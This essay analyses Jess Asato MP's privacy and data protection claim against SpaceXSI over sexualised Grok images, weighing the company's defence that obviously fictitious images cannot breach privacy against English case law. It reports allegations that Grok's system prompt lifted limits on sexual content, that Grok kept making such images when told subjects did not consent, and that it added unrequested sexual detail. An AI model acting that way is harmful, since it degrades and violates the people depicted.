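# SpaceXSI's argument that obviously fictitious Grok images cannot breach Jess Asato's privacy

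## The images, the lawsuit and the privacy claim

Jess Asato is the Labour member of Parliament for Lowestoft. In June 2026 she sued the American company that makes Grok, an AI chatbot, over sexualised images of her that people had made with it in January and spread on the social network X. Her claim, in the High Court in London, is for breach of data protection law and misuse of private information, the English civil wrong of using or disclosing someone's private information without justification. The company denies liability on both grounds. It argues against the misuse claim that reasonable viewers would recognise the images still online as AI-generated inventions, so Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

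No English court appears to have ruled on the argument that obviously fictitious images cannot breach privacy. Slaughter and May (2026), a London law firm, believed Asato's case to be the first in England over non-consensual intimate deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or recordings that show a real person in something that did not happen). The firm also noted that the courts had not yet tested either of her two grounds against the output of generative AI.

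### Grok's image edits

Grok has a public account on X. Users can ask it to alter a photograph, and it posts the result publicly. X offered users a feature for changing real photographs on 29 December 2025, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. Interest rose sharply two days later, when Elon Musk, who controls both Grok and X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Many users then asked the account to undress women and children in photographs. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

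Estimates of how many of these images were sexual differ. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, drew a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images that Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. It classed about 65 per cent of the sample as sexualised, meaning that they showed someone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Scaled up, that gives 3,002,712 images, or roughly 190 a minute. The sample also held 101 sexualised images of children, from which the centre estimated a total of 23,338. The New York Times ran two AI models over 525,000 images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated a total of 1.8 million sexualised images. Because the newspaper counted only images of women and meant its figure to be conservative, the two estimates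 are closer than they look.

Neither number measures how many people were wronged. The Independent reported that the centre did not examine the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell how many images were edits of real photographs, whether the originals were already sexualised, or whether the people in them had consented. More than 100 campaigners and organisations later backed Asato in a joint statement that counted three million "non-consensual" images of women and children, a claim that goes further than the sample can support.

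On 8 January, or 9 January in some reports, X limited image creation to paying users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on edits that undress people. But in early February Reuters found that Grok was still generating sexualised images of people, even when the user warned it that the subject did not consent.

### The images of Asato

Asato had by then spent a year and a half campaigning for a ban on nudification apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. In a post on 6 January, she described using AI to undress women without their consent as "sexual assault designed to degrade and humiliate". About five days later, according to JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk’s xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026), which describes her court filing, users began asking Grok for the same kind of image of her. She replied publicly on 12 January, about a day later, that she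 had not consented, and called it "digital sexual abuse". At that point X had put image creation behind a subscription but had not yet added its restrictions on undressing people.

The material varies in ways that matter for the law. By Asato's account, some pictures put her in a bikini, while others attached extremist political symbols to her or caricatured her as pregnant in a kitchen. Someone also turned a television interview she gave into a video of men preparing to sexually assault her, which contained no nudity. She told WIRED that much of the content was not "nudified" and that her complaint was the lack of consent (Tech Times UK, *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images*, 2026).

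Accounts differ slightly on what happened to the images afterwards. Asato says that X repeatedly rejected reports from her and others, and that the material came down only after a lawyer made contact. Computer Weekly's *Labour MP Jess Asato launches legal action over Grok deepfakes* (2026) reports that her solicitor, Ravi Naik of the law firm AWO, said in June that the firm had secured the removal of the offending images. The company's later defence makes clear that some pictures of her stayed up. The company says it removed those that broke its terms, including the video, and it applies the fictitiousness argument to the rest.

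### The company

The defendant has changed its name twice since January. When users made the images it was X.AI LLC, usually called xAI, which made Grok and owned X. Offlimits (2026), a Dutch foundation that sued the same company in Amsterdam, described it in the summons as trading under the name Grok from an address in Palo Alto, California. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, then bought it in a deal that Fortune (2026) reported in early February. The company it bought became SpaceXAI, and on 4 October Musk posted that he would rename it SpaceXSI. Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026) attributed the change to President Trump's push to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The defence gives the full name as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC. From here on, "SpaceXSI" refers to the company at every date, including before it took that name.

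SpaceX now owns both SpaceXSI and X. Asato's claim is against SpaceXSI, as the maker of Grok, for the way it built the tool and for the pictures it published. Her solicitors also complain that X was slow to take material down, but her case is not framed around that complaint.

### What Asato alleges

Asato filed her claim on 3 June 2026. The details of her case emerged on 28 July, with news of her particulars of claim, the document in which a claimant sets out her case before trial. The defendant responds in a document called a defence. Neither document is evidence or a court finding, so everything in the next few paragraphs is allegation.

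Asato's central factual allegation concerns Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before any user types a word. Her lawyers say the prompt stated that Grok had "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" and should "assume good intent". As a result, they say, Grok carried out requests that other chatbots would refuse. An agency report carried by GDN Online includes two more lines from the filings. One removed restrictions on "fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes". The other, which helps the company somewhat, instructed Grok not to help users who were "clearly trying to engage in criminal activity". The line about fiction could be read either way, since on its face it covers invented material and does not mention photographs of real people.

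Asato also alleges that Grok added sexual detail nobody had asked for. Her example is the video, where she says no user requested elements such as her clothing being pulled up. If she can prove this, it will matter a lot, because part of SpaceXSI's answer on data protection is that it did not determine what users typed. Her lawyers also say that the company had weakened earlier safety filters and that it moved a "spicy mode" behind a paid subscription from about 9 January.

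On these facts she pleads misuse of private information and breach of data protection law, two grounds that press reports have confused. ABC News' *UK lawmaker says she is suing Elon Musk's company* (2026), an Associated Press story, says she cited misuse of private information "under the Data Protection Act", but judges developed that wrong separately from the statute. The data protection ground relies on several articles of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the European data protection regulation, and on the Data Protection Act 2018. It treats SpaceXSI as the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, both for Grok's design, training and instructions and for the images it published.

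Her filing also cites criminal law, including section 66E of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, which makes it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent. That section took effect only in February 2026, after the events in the claim. It may help her show how Parliament regards such images, but it did not apply to images made in January.

She asks the court for:

- a declaration, which is a formal ruling that the company acted unlawfully;
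- damages, including aggravated damages, an extra sum for the added hurt that a defendant's conduct causes;
- compensation under Article 82 of the UK GDPR;
- a compliance order under section 167 of the Data Protection Act, requiring SpaceXSI to delete every copy of the images and to take "effective and permanent technical measures" so that Grok can neither generate images of her nor train on her data.

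The last of these would go furthest, because it would require changes to Grok itself. It is available only for breaches of data protection law, so a court that accepted the fictitiousness argument in full and rejected the privacy ground would still have to decide whether to make the order.

Lucie Audibert, another of Asato's solicitors, predicted in Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026) that the argument would be about whether a deepfake is "an image of the victim, in which she has an expectation of privacy". She argued that making an image that looks exactly like someone, in order to degrade or harm her, is a misuse of private information. Her argument depends on the image's likeness and purpose, while the defence depends on whether viewers would believe the image.

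### Where the case stands

SpaceXSI's defence is dated 29 October, and the press reported it on 19 and 20 November. The coverage, including Claims Journal's *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit* (2026), mentions no reply from Asato, no hearing and no trial date. At the end of July, The Next Web's *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* had also reported that there was no hearing date. JURIST describes the compliance order as a separate filing of 28 July, while other reports describe it as something she seeks in the claim. The court had not granted the order by 28 October, according to Tech Times UK.

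Normally, a claimant may file a reply to the defence, and a judge then sets a timetable for exchanging documents and witness statements and for trial. The exchange of documents could matter more than usual here, because Audibert says her team has "very limited information" about how Grok works.

### Misuse of private information

For most of its history, English law gave people no general right to privacy, and the House of Lords declined to create one as late as 2003, in *Wainwright v Home Office*. Claimants could instead sue for breach of confidence, an old action against people who betrayed secrets. This suited claims against a disloyal employee or friend but worked poorly against a newspaper that had no relationship with the claimant and had found the information itself. The Human Rights Act 1998 brought into domestic law Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the right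 to respect for private life, and Article 10, the right to freedom of expression. Judges then had to develop breach of confidence so that it respected both rights.

*Campbell v MGN* (2004) concerned a Daily Mirror report that the model Naomi Campbell, who had publicly denied taking drugs, was attending Narcotics Anonymous meetings. The paper also printed photographs of her in the street outside one. Campbell accepted that the paper could report her addiction and the fact that she was having treatment, because this corrected her false denial, but she objected to the details of the treatment and to the photographs. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, found for her by three to two, and her damages were £3,500. Lord Nicholls, who dissented, gave this type of legal action its modern name when he wrote that its essence was now better described as misuse of private information. The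 judges disagreed much less about the principles than about how to apply them to a celebrity who had lied.

In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), the Supreme Court described misuse of private information as strict liability for deliberate acts. It does not depend on carelessness, although Computer Weekly calls it "akin to negligence". The wrong grew out of *Campbell*, where the core of what the Mirror printed about Campbell was true and the harm lay in publishing it. The court in *Campbell* did not have to decide whether the wrong also covers a picture of something that never happened.

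A court assesses a privacy claim in two stages. In the first, the claimant must show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information. This test is objective, so the court asks what a reasonable person of ordinary sensibilities would feel in the claimant's position. Whether she is unusually sensitive or insensitive does not decide the question.

The standard guide to that question comes from *Murray v Express Newspapers* (2008). A photographer with a long lens had taken a picture of the infant son of the novelist J. K. Rowling as his parents pushed him along an Edinburgh street, and a Sunday newspaper published it. The High Court struck the boy's claim out, on the view that an ordinary walk in public was not private. The Court of Appeal restored it, holding that the question is a broad one which takes in all the circumstances. Those circumstances include:

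- who the claimant is, for instance a child or a public figure;
- what the claimant was doing;
- where it was happening;
- the nature and purpose of the intrusion;
- whether the claimant had consented, and, if not, whether the publisher knew that or could have worked it out;
- the effect on the claimant;
- how the information came into the publisher's hands, and for what purpose.

No item on the list is decisive, and courts can consider factors that are not on it. The Supreme Court approved the list and the two-stage test in *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022).

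The court reaches the second stage only if the claimant succeeds at the first. It then weighs her Article 8 right against the publisher's Article 10 right, and neither has automatic priority. Under *Re S*, another House of Lords decision of 2004, the judge looks closely at how much each right matters on the particular facts, the reasons for restricting each, and whether the restriction would be proportionate. At this stage the publisher can argue that the public had a good reason to know, or that the publication was part of a political debate. In *Campbell* the majority thought that the Mirror could have corrected the record without publishing the details of Naomi Campbell's therapy and the photographs.

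SpaceXSI makes its argument that the images are obviously fictitious at the first stage. If the argument succeeds, the privacy claim fails for those images, and the company does not have to show that publishing them served any purpose.

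## What SpaceXSI's defence says

Neither side appears to have published the defence. Its wording is public only through a Reuters report by Sam Tobin, which Claims Journal carried on 20 November. The report quotes two short passages and paraphrases the rest. Before that, the company had said almost nothing about the case. It did not answer reporters' questions in July, when The Next Web noted that Musk had not addressed the claim publicly either.

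The longer of the two quoted passages concerns pictures of Asato that the company left online. Its lawyers argue that "reasonable and sensible persons viewing that content" would understand it "to be AI-generated, fictitious and implausible … rather than as realistic images". The phrase "obviously fictitious" and the legal conclusion that Asato therefore has no reasonable expectation of privacy are in Tobin's words. In the quotation, the company claims only that sensible people would understand the images to be fictitious. This is a slightly weaker claim, because people can work out that a picture is fake even when it isn't obvious. The ellipsis is in the Reuters report, and the missing words could matter.

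### The images that stayed online

SpaceXSI says it removed the AI-generated images of Asato that broke its terms, including the assault video, and allowed others to remain. The Reuters report gives no number for either group and does not describe the images that remained. *Labour MP launches legal against against Elon Musk's AI firm* (Tomlinson, 2026), a GB News report from the day after Asato sued, mentions the video and two of the pictures but does not say which of them were still up. It is therefore unclear whether the company is defending a sexualised picture or only political mockery.

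The company's own rules offer a weak clue. In January it promised "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity and "unwanted sexual content", according to Computer Weekly. If it applied that promise to Asato's pictures, it should have removed everything it regarded as sexual, leaving mainly the caricatures and the pictures with extremist symbols. But a bikini picture is not nudity, and the company might not consider it sexual. Its January block on generating people in revealing clothing applied only "where it's illegal".

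Ravi Naik said in June that AWO had got the offending images removed, but he may have been referring only to the posts the firm had complained about. Speaking about victims in general, his colleague Lucie Audibert later told Computer Weekly that getting everything removed often takes a few rounds of correspondence.

If publishing the video in January was a misuse of private information, removing it limits the harm, and perhaps the damages, but does not undo the misuse. SpaceXSI denies liability for all the material, but its answer on privacy for the images it removed is not public.

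The video is also a problem for the argument about the other images. The company sorted the pictures by its terms of use, but its legal argument depends on what viewers would believe, and the two tests can give different results. A sensible person who saw Grok post that video would not have concluded that a gang of men had really attacked an MP, so on the company's reasoning Asato had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the video either. SpaceXSI could accept this and say it removed the video only as a matter of policy. If it instead accepts that some depictions are bad enough to breach privacy even when nobody believes them, it needs another reason why the images it kept are different.

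### The argument in steps

With the conclusion that Tobin reports, the argument runs as follows:

1. Reasonable and sensible people who saw the remaining images would understand that AI had made them, that they were fictitious and that what they showed was implausible.
2. Those people would therefore not take them as realistic images of Asato.
3. So Asato has no reasonable expectation of privacy in them.

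Step 1 is a factual claim that a judge could test by looking at each post, and the answer might differ between posts. The standard is objective, so Asato could not defeat the claim merely by finding a few users who were fooled.

Whether step 2 follows depends on the word "realistic", which can describe how a picture looks or whether it shows something that happened. A good AI edit is realistic in the first sense, even to viewers who know it is fake. Step 2 follows only in the second sense, and then it adds little to step 1, because it only repeats that viewers would know the scene was invented. They would still recognise Asato in the picture, just as people must recognise her in a caricature for it to work.

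Step 3 does not follow from step 2 without the further premise that a person can reasonably expect privacy in an image only if sensible viewers would take it to show something real. Neither quoted passage contains this premise, and most of the dispute over the privacy claim is about whether it is true.

SpaceXSI has a respectable argument that obviously fictitious images cannot breach Asato's privacy. The tort of misuse of private information protects information, and a picture that nobody believes is real gives viewers no information about its subject. Nobody who sees a fake of Asato in a bikini learns what she looks like in one. The Mirror, by contrast, revealed a secret when it printed the details of Naomi Campbell's treatment.

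Asato's side sees a different harm. She told BBC Radio Suffolk, in remarks quoted by Computer Weekly, that the people making these images "want to remove women's choice and consent over their own image". If the harm is a loss of control over one's own likeness, it occurs whether or not anyone believes the images are real. Audibert's argument from likeness and purpose does not depend on that belief either.

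The premise also changes whose point of view counts. At the first stage of a privacy claim, the court asks what a reasonable person in the claimant's position would feel, whereas SpaceXSI asks what reasonable people looking at the picture would think. A woman might be quite sure that no sensible viewer would think a picture of her was real, and still reasonably expect that nobody would make and publish it. The company has to explain why the viewers' understanding should settle what she was entitled to expect.

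Taken strictly, the premise would also let a caption defeat a privacy claim, which few people would welcome. Suppose someone made a convincing fake nude of a private individual and posted it with a clear caption saying that AI had made it. Sensible viewers would believe the caption, so she would have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the picture. Her claim would fail at the first stage, before any court asked why he had posted it.

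SpaceXSI could avoid this by making a weaker argument, that viewers' disbelief is one of the circumstances a court should consider and that it counts heavily against Asato for these particular images. That would fit better with the broad test in *Murray*, but the company would then have to address the other factors listed there, such as the lack of consent. Tobin's paraphrase reads more like the strict version. The full defence may well contain both arguments, since English defendants often add a second in case the first fails.

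### False, recognisably false and implausible

The company's phrase "AI-generated, fictitious and implausible" runs together several ideas that need separating.

The images are *false* in the sense that the scenes in them never took place. Nobody disputes this, and it is part of Asato's own complaint. By itself, it does little to support the company's defence, because English courts have allowed privacy claims over untrue information. An edited image can also be partly genuine. The face may come from a real photograph, and the assault video began as a real interview.

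An image is *recognisably false* if a sensible viewer would realise that the scene never took place. This depends on the viewer and the setting as well as the picture. A fabricated photograph of Asato having lunch with a colleague would be false, but most people could not tell.

*Implausible* means that a scene is unlikely to happen, which can be true of real events. A fake image can show a plausible scene, such as a woman wearing a bikini or standing in a kitchen while pregnant. The word better fits a picture of a Labour MP displaying extremist symbols, because that conflicts with what people know about her.

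The company's argument works only if the images are recognisably false, and implausibility helps only as evidence of that. This evidence is awkward to rely on because more extreme invented scenes are generally less plausible. The defence would therefore be stronger for a depiction of a violent assault than for a swimwear picture, and such a rule would give people the least protection against the worst images.

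An image can be recognisably fake without looking crude, and the company's first step is strongest on this point. Computer Weekly gives the typical request on X as "hey @grok put her in a bikini". A user posted something like this publicly, often in reply to a woman's own photograph, and the Grok account posted the altered version underneath. Anyone reading the thread could see the request and the chatbot's name on the result, so they would know the image was fake even if it looked like a real photograph. By the time users began requesting images of Asato, the trend was well over a week old, so regular users of X had every reason to know that the images were fake.

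This evidence is lost once the picture leaves the thread. If someone saves the file and posts it on another site, or sends it to a constituent, the new viewer sees no request above it and no chatbot's name beside it, and may take it for a real photograph of Asato. The quoted passage concerns people viewing the content that SpaceXSI left up, which presumably means the posts as they appear on X. The company can say it is responsible only for those. Asato could reply that anyone who publishes a picture on a social network should expect people to copy it.

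### The company's other answers

SpaceXSI also denies breaching data protection law, partly because it "did not determine the content of the relevant users' prompts". It says Asato is not entitled to the compliance order, though the Reuters report does not give the grounds.

In its point about prompts, SpaceXSI places responsibility on the people who typed them. It took the same position in July, when it sued a man in the United States, alleging that he had misused Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Claims Journal describes that case as one of the first of its kind brought by an AI company.

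SpaceXSI argues both that users are responsible for the images and that nobody would have believed the images were real. These defences are separate, so the company can lose one and still win on the other. For example, if a court held that a fake can breach privacy whether or not anyone believes it, SpaceXSI could still say that the user had misused the information.

### Asato's reply

Asato responded in a statement on 19 November that "SpaceX SI wants to have it both ways". By her account, the company admits that it made the model, that it took images from around the internet, that it reworked users' requests "to add its own graphic details", and that an account under its control posted the results. Yet she said it also claims to be "a neutral bystander without legal responsibility". The press appears to have reported no other direct reaction to the defence since.

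In English civil procedure, a defendant must admit each allegation, deny it or require the claimant to prove it, and the claimant normally does not have to prove what the defendant has admitted. If the defence contains the four admissions that Asato describes, she has already established a good part of her factual case. However, the Reuters report attributes the admissions only to her and does not quote the passages supposed to contain them.

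The admission about rewriting would help her most. In many image generators, a language model expands the user's short request into a fuller description, and an image model draws from that description. If Grok worked this way, the company could truthfully say that it did not determine what users typed, even though its own system wrote the instructions that produced the picture. That would support her allegation, which JURIST reported, about unrequested details in the assault video.

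Nearly all of this concerns who is responsible for the images. It would help Asato show that SpaceXSI made and published them, but it does not answer the argument that sensible viewers would have known they were fake. Only her remark about pulling images from the internet might help answer it. If she means that Grok used real photographs of her, the results were not pure invention, and she could argue that they contained something of hers. She may mean only that the company trained the model on pictures from the web, which would be much less relevant to the images of her.

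Asato does not have to answer every point of the defence in a press statement, and can deal with fictitiousness in a formal reply or at trial. Her complaint that the company wants it both ways could also help her there. In the original threads, the clearest sign that a picture was fake was that the Grok account had posted it. The more SpaceXSI relies on this to show that nobody was deceived, the more attention it draws to its own part in publishing the picture.

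## How English law treats false private information

Since 2006 English courts have asked whether information is of a private kind, and they have not let defendants avoid liability by proving it untrue. Most of the cases behind this rule do not defeat SpaceXSI's narrower argument about recognisable fakes, because the people who spread the falsehoods wanted others to believe them. One case, about a threat to publish a novella, is much harder for the company to answer.

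### The rule in McKennitt v Ash

Loreena McKennitt is a Canadian folk musician who has sold millions of recordings and carefully guards her private life. In 2005 Niema Ash, a former friend who had worked on one of her tours, published a book about their friendship. It covered McKennitt's relationships, her health and her grief after her fiancé drowned in 1998. After a trial, Mr Justice Eady banned further publication of a significant part of the book. Lord Justice Buxton dismissed Ash's appeal in *Ash & Anor v McKennitt & Ors* (2006), and the other two Court of Appeal judges agreed.

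The argument about falsity concerned the last forty pages of Ash's book, which dealt with a quarrel over a house in London. In 1997 McKennitt put £30,000 towards a house that Ash and her partner, Tim Fowkes, were buying, and Fowkes accepted that she would own a third of it. He remortgaged it the following year without telling her. She eventually sued, and the parties settled on confidential terms. Ash reopened the quarrel in the book and presented McKennitt as a vindictive hypocrite. Eady found all or almost all of these allegations untrue.

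Ash had insisted throughout the trial that her book was true. After the court found against her on that point, her lawyer, David Price, argued on appeal that if the allegations were false, McKennitt could have no claim for breach of confidence, whether or not she could sue for defamation (paragraph 78).

Buxton replied in paragraph 79 that it would not reflect well on English law if this argument succeeded. McKennitt had disproved the allegations only because Ash claimed a public interest in exposing her. In paragraph 80 he stated the rule that if the material is by its nature the sort that the law of confidence protects, a defendant cannot take away the claimant's Article 8 protection "simply by demonstrating that the matter is untrue".

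Lord Justice Longmore put it more broadly in paragraph 86, writing that the question is "whether the information is private not whether it is true or false" and that judges should be wary of being sidetracked by whether it is true. He added in paragraph 87 that truth may matter later, when a defendant argues that the public ought to know. But the privacy claim does not disappear if the material then turns out to be false.

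The court had to reject Price's argument to uphold the ban on those forty pages, so the ruling binds the High Court judge who hears Asato's claim. SpaceXSI can still point to differences. Ash presented her book as a true account and wanted readers to believe it. Her false allegations were also based on a real private matter, involving a loan, letters and a settlement, whereas a picture of a scene that never happened has no such basis. Buxton also stressed, in paragraph 15, that the two women's friendship created a duty of confidence. SpaceXSI had no such relationship with Asato, but the modern claim does not require one.

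Buxton's rule also requires the material to be private "by its nature". He did not have to say what makes a wholly invented scene private. Asato would say that its subject does, such as sex or the naked body. SpaceXSI would say that a scene can be private only if people learn something about her from it.

The company might cite an older case, *Interbrew v Financial Times* (2002), which concerned a source who had passed on false information. Sebastian Gittes (2025), in his Durham University thesis *An Analysis of the Theoretical Underpinnings of Privacy and Reputation*, reads it as holding that a falsehood cannot be part of a protected confidence. Longmore described cases like *Interbrew* as "entirely different". The question there was whether the law should protect the person who spread the falsehood, whereas Asato is the person the falsehood was about.

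### How later courts applied it

*Bull v Desporte* (2019) resembled *McKennitt*, except that the parties had been lovers. Gareth Bull and his then wife had won about £41 million on the lottery. After the marriage ended, he had a relationship with Donna Desporte, who later published a book, *Google Me No Lies*, according to Wiggin's *High Court awards damages for misuse of private information*. The judge found that 36 passages misused Bull's private information about his sex life, his divorce, his children and his health. The court awarded him £12,500 in total (5RB, *Defendant ordered to pay £10,000 in general and £2,500 in aggravated damages*).

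Bull disputed some of what Desporte had written. In *Saving 'Souls'?*, a book chapter on deepfakes and English privacy law, Rebecca Moosavian (2026) reports that Mr Justice Knowles again treated truth as irrelevant to whether the passages were private. But Desporte had published them in an autobiography that she was asking readers to believe.

*Applause Store v Raphael* (2008) looks closer to Asato's case because it involved a fabrication on a social network. Grant Raphael made a Facebook profile in the name of Mathew Firsht, an old school friend he had fallen out with. New Law Journal's *Anonymity no longer guaranteed online* (2008) describes how the profile mixed real details, such as Firsht's date of birth, with allegations about his sexuality and politics. Firsht won £15,000 for libel and £2,000 for breach of privacy, and his company won £5,000 for libel.

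The case helps Asato less than it seems to. SCL's *Facebook Libel and Privacy Breach* (2008) describes the profile as containing "admittedly private information", so the judge did not have to decide whether invented details could be private. Raphael's trick also depended on people believing that the profile was Firsht's own, whereas the pictures of Asato appeared under Grok's name.

The Supreme Court endorsed the rule in *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), which concerned a news report that a businessman was under criminal investigation. At paragraph 111 the court said that misuse of private information protects private life "whether the information is true or false". That is the highest authority Asato has on falsity, but the point was not in dispute, because Bloomberg had conceded that truth made no difference to liability. Bloomberg had also presented its report of the investigation as fact, and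 the report was accurate.

### Mullen v Lyles and the limits of the rule

Mr Justice Fordham (2025) gives the fullest recent discussion in *Joseph Alexander Mullen v Oliver Lyles*. Mullen, an events organiser, sued Lyles, a former friend, over messages and a call that allegedly accused him of sexual assault at a music festival. Mullen says that the encounter was consensual and that Lyles invented the accusation after they fell out. Lyles says the accusation is true. A junior judge had struck out the privacy claim before trial, and Fordham restored it. He assumed for the appeal that Mullen's account was right, and made no findings about what had happened. On that account, Lyles sent the accusation to Mullen's business associates intending them to believe it.

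Fordham began with the orthodox rule that information about someone's health, sex life, self-harm or grief is private whether or not it is accurate. Truth and falsity are therefore "not the point" at the first stage. The question is whether the information is anybody else's business and whether the individual "remains in control". That language fits Asato's complaint that other people took control of how she appeared.

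He then qualified the rule, saying that it was a principle that allows some nuance, even at the first stage, and not a rigid ban on looking at truth. A court can consider the falsity of the information as one of the circumstances. He relied partly on Eady's 2011 remark that truth or falsity "can often be irrelevant", which implies that it is sometimes relevant.

This qualification is probably the most useful recent authority for SpaceXSI. It supports the weaker version of the company's argument, in which viewers' disbelief is one circumstance among others, but not the strict version. Fordham also said that falsity alone does not defeat a privacy claim, and automatically barring claims over recognisable fakes would be as rigid as the rule he rejected.

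The *Murray* factors include what the claimant was doing and where. Fordham also left open whether, in a case about a false accusation, the court should assess these by what really happened or by what the accuser said had happened. Nobody showed him any authority that answered this question, which fake images make harder.

In Asato's case, no real activity took place, so a court that looked only at reality would find nothing private to intrude on, which would favour SpaceXSI. If the court looked at what the picture shows, it could find a sexual scene, which is private by nature. Moosavian accepts that these two factors fit deepfakes badly, but points out that claimants have won cases about false written accounts without them.

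### Why falsity usually makes no difference

Judges have said rather little about why truth should be irrelevant. Moosavian finds three reasons in the cases:

- Article 8 also protects reputation, which falsehoods can damage.
- Ignoring truth spares judges from having to decide disputed facts at urgent hearings.
- A story about someone's private life brings unwanted attention whether or not it is true, and people may believe it anyway.

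*Cooper v Turrell* (2011) shows how false private information can cause harm when people believe it. The defendant published information about a chief executive's health and wrongly said that he had a brain tumour. To correct this, he had to disclose private information about his actual condition to his board and clients.

These reasons are weaker when everybody knows the material is invented. A picture that nobody believes does less damage to reputation, at least if reputation means what people think someone has done. A judge has no difficult facts to decide if both sides agree that the scene never happened. Asato does not have to publish real photographs of herself to prove that a Grok picture is fake.

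A woman whose sexualised picture spreads on a social network may get unwanted attention from strangers who look at it, comment on it and send it to her, even if they all know that a chatbot made it. SpaceXSI's distinction between obviously fictitious images and believable ones is therefore real, but it does not remove every reason for protecting her. Whether unwanted attention is enough of a reason depends largely on *P v Quigley*.

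### The threatened novella

Mark Quigley worked for an organisation until 1999 and later fell into a long dispute with it and with a married couple, known in court as P and Q. Q was the organisation's former chief executive. In November 2007 Quigley wrote a letter in which he seemed to threaten to publish a "novella" online that would show the couple, thinly disguised, taking part in sexual activities he had made up.

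In *P & ors v. Quigley* (2008), Mr Justice Eady granted the couple a permanent injunction. He accepted that the activities were imaginary, but thought that publication would plainly be likely to cause distress and embarrassment, and would be an "unacceptable intrusion" into an intimate part of their lives (paragraph 6). He held that their Article 8 rights were plainly engaged and outweighed Quigley's freedom to publish, since no conceivable public interest was at stake (paragraph 7). The injunction used similar terms to his earlier temporary order, which had covered any "information or purported information" about their sexual and private conduct.

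Gittes, following the academic John Hartshorne, arranges false privacy cases along a spectrum from true stories with small errors to complete inventions, with *McKennitt* in the middle and *Quigley* at the far end. The scenes threatened in *Quigley* were not based on any real loan, illness or affair. Eady also gave reasons that do not mention deception. If distress and intrusion into an intimate area are enough, Asato can say that the images of her caused both.

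Quigley called the novella fiction, so on its face it did not invite readers to believe it. But a thin disguise can work as a hint, and a reader who recognised the couple might well have wondered how much was true. Eady himself called the contents "scurrilous allegations", which suggests that some readers might have taken them as claims about real people, but he made no finding on whether readers were invited to believe them. SpaceXSI can argue that the novella threatened the couple with gossip and suspicion, and that someone who sees a request to Grok with the result underneath has no reason to wonder whether the image is real.

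That is a fair distinction, though the company must read into the judgment a concern that Eady did not express. Another difference is that Quigley's story was sexual throughout, while the pictures of Asato that stayed online may include political caricatures with no sexual content. *Quigley* would be of little help to her on those. Quigley was also writing to hurt two people he knew, and Eady thought publication would cause only embarrassment and distress. Asato would answer that users who asked a chatbot to undress her, days after she had condemned the practice, had much the same purpose.

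The bigger weakness of *Quigley* is that Quigley, who represented himself, put forward no defence to the privacy claim. It emerged at the hearing that he was not particularly concerned about an injunction protecting the couple, because he mainly wanted to be free to criticise the organisation. Eady gave summary judgment, deciding the claim without a trial because no defence had a realistic prospect of success. He had no reason to consider whether readers' disbelief could defeat an expectation of privacy.

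A case's weight also depends on the type of order made. An interim injunction only holds the position until trial. The judge asks whether the claimant is likely to win, often at short notice and sometimes without hearing from the defendant, and the trial judge can reach the opposite conclusion. An interim order does not settle the law for later courts, although its reasoning can be persuasive. Eady's order of November 2007, made the day after the date on Quigley's letter, was interim. His order of May 2008 was final, so *Quigley* carries more weight than the many privacy cases that ended with a temporary injunction. Even so, one High Court judge does not strictly bind another. The judge in Asato's case would normally follow Eady but could depart from him for a good reason, and the absence of any argument in *Quigley* might be one.

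Fordham cited *Quigley* in 2025 as a claim that succeeded over fictitious sexual activities, and later judges have not treated it as an oddity. Its academic critics include Patrick O'Callaghan, whom Gittes quotes as warning that injunctions this sweeping could prohibit an astonishingly wide range of information, a worry that a novelist who borrows from life might reasonably share. *Quigley* is still the closest English decision to Asato's case on falsity, and it favours her.

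### From words to pictures

*Quigley* was about text, so to rely on it Asato has to show that the same protection covers pictures. *Douglas v Hello!* (2005), a case about unauthorised photographs of a celebrity wedding, appears to help her. The Court of Appeal regarded photographs as especially intrusive because they convey more than a written account can.

Courts have applied the same reasoning to sexual images. In *Mosley v News Group* (2008), Max Mosley, the head of world motor sport, won his case against the News of the World for publishing secretly filmed footage of him with five prostitutes. Amber Melville-Brown reported in the Law Gazette that the footage was viewed about 1.4 million times. In *AMP v Persons Unknown* (2011) and *Contostavlos v Mendahun* (2012), women obtained orders against the spread of intimate images they had made to share with their partners. When she assessed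 damages in *FGX v Gaunt* (2023), the judge treated online image abuse as more serious than a book's written account of sex. In *ZXC*, the Supreme Court listed nudity and the intimate details of relationships among the things people can normally expect to keep private.

All these images were real. The footage of Mosley showed what he had done and the pictures in *AMP* showed the claimant's own body, but a fake image shows neither a person's real conduct nor their real body.

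Moosavian argues that the law already protects people against false written stories about their private lives. Courts regard images as more intrusive than text, and audiences are more likely to believe them. The law would therefore have a logical gap if a court would stop someone publishing an invented story that a woman had a sexual liaison but would allow a deepfake of the same liaison. Moosavian applied this reasoning to Asato's claim in an August 2026 post on the media law blog Inforrm.

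She also compares a person's face with their name. A name is not secret, but attaching it to an invented sexual story can invade that person's privacy. Likewise, it should not matter that Grok's users could find ordinary photographs of Asato anywhere online. This seems right, and it rebuts any suggestion that Asato gave up her privacy by being photographed in public.

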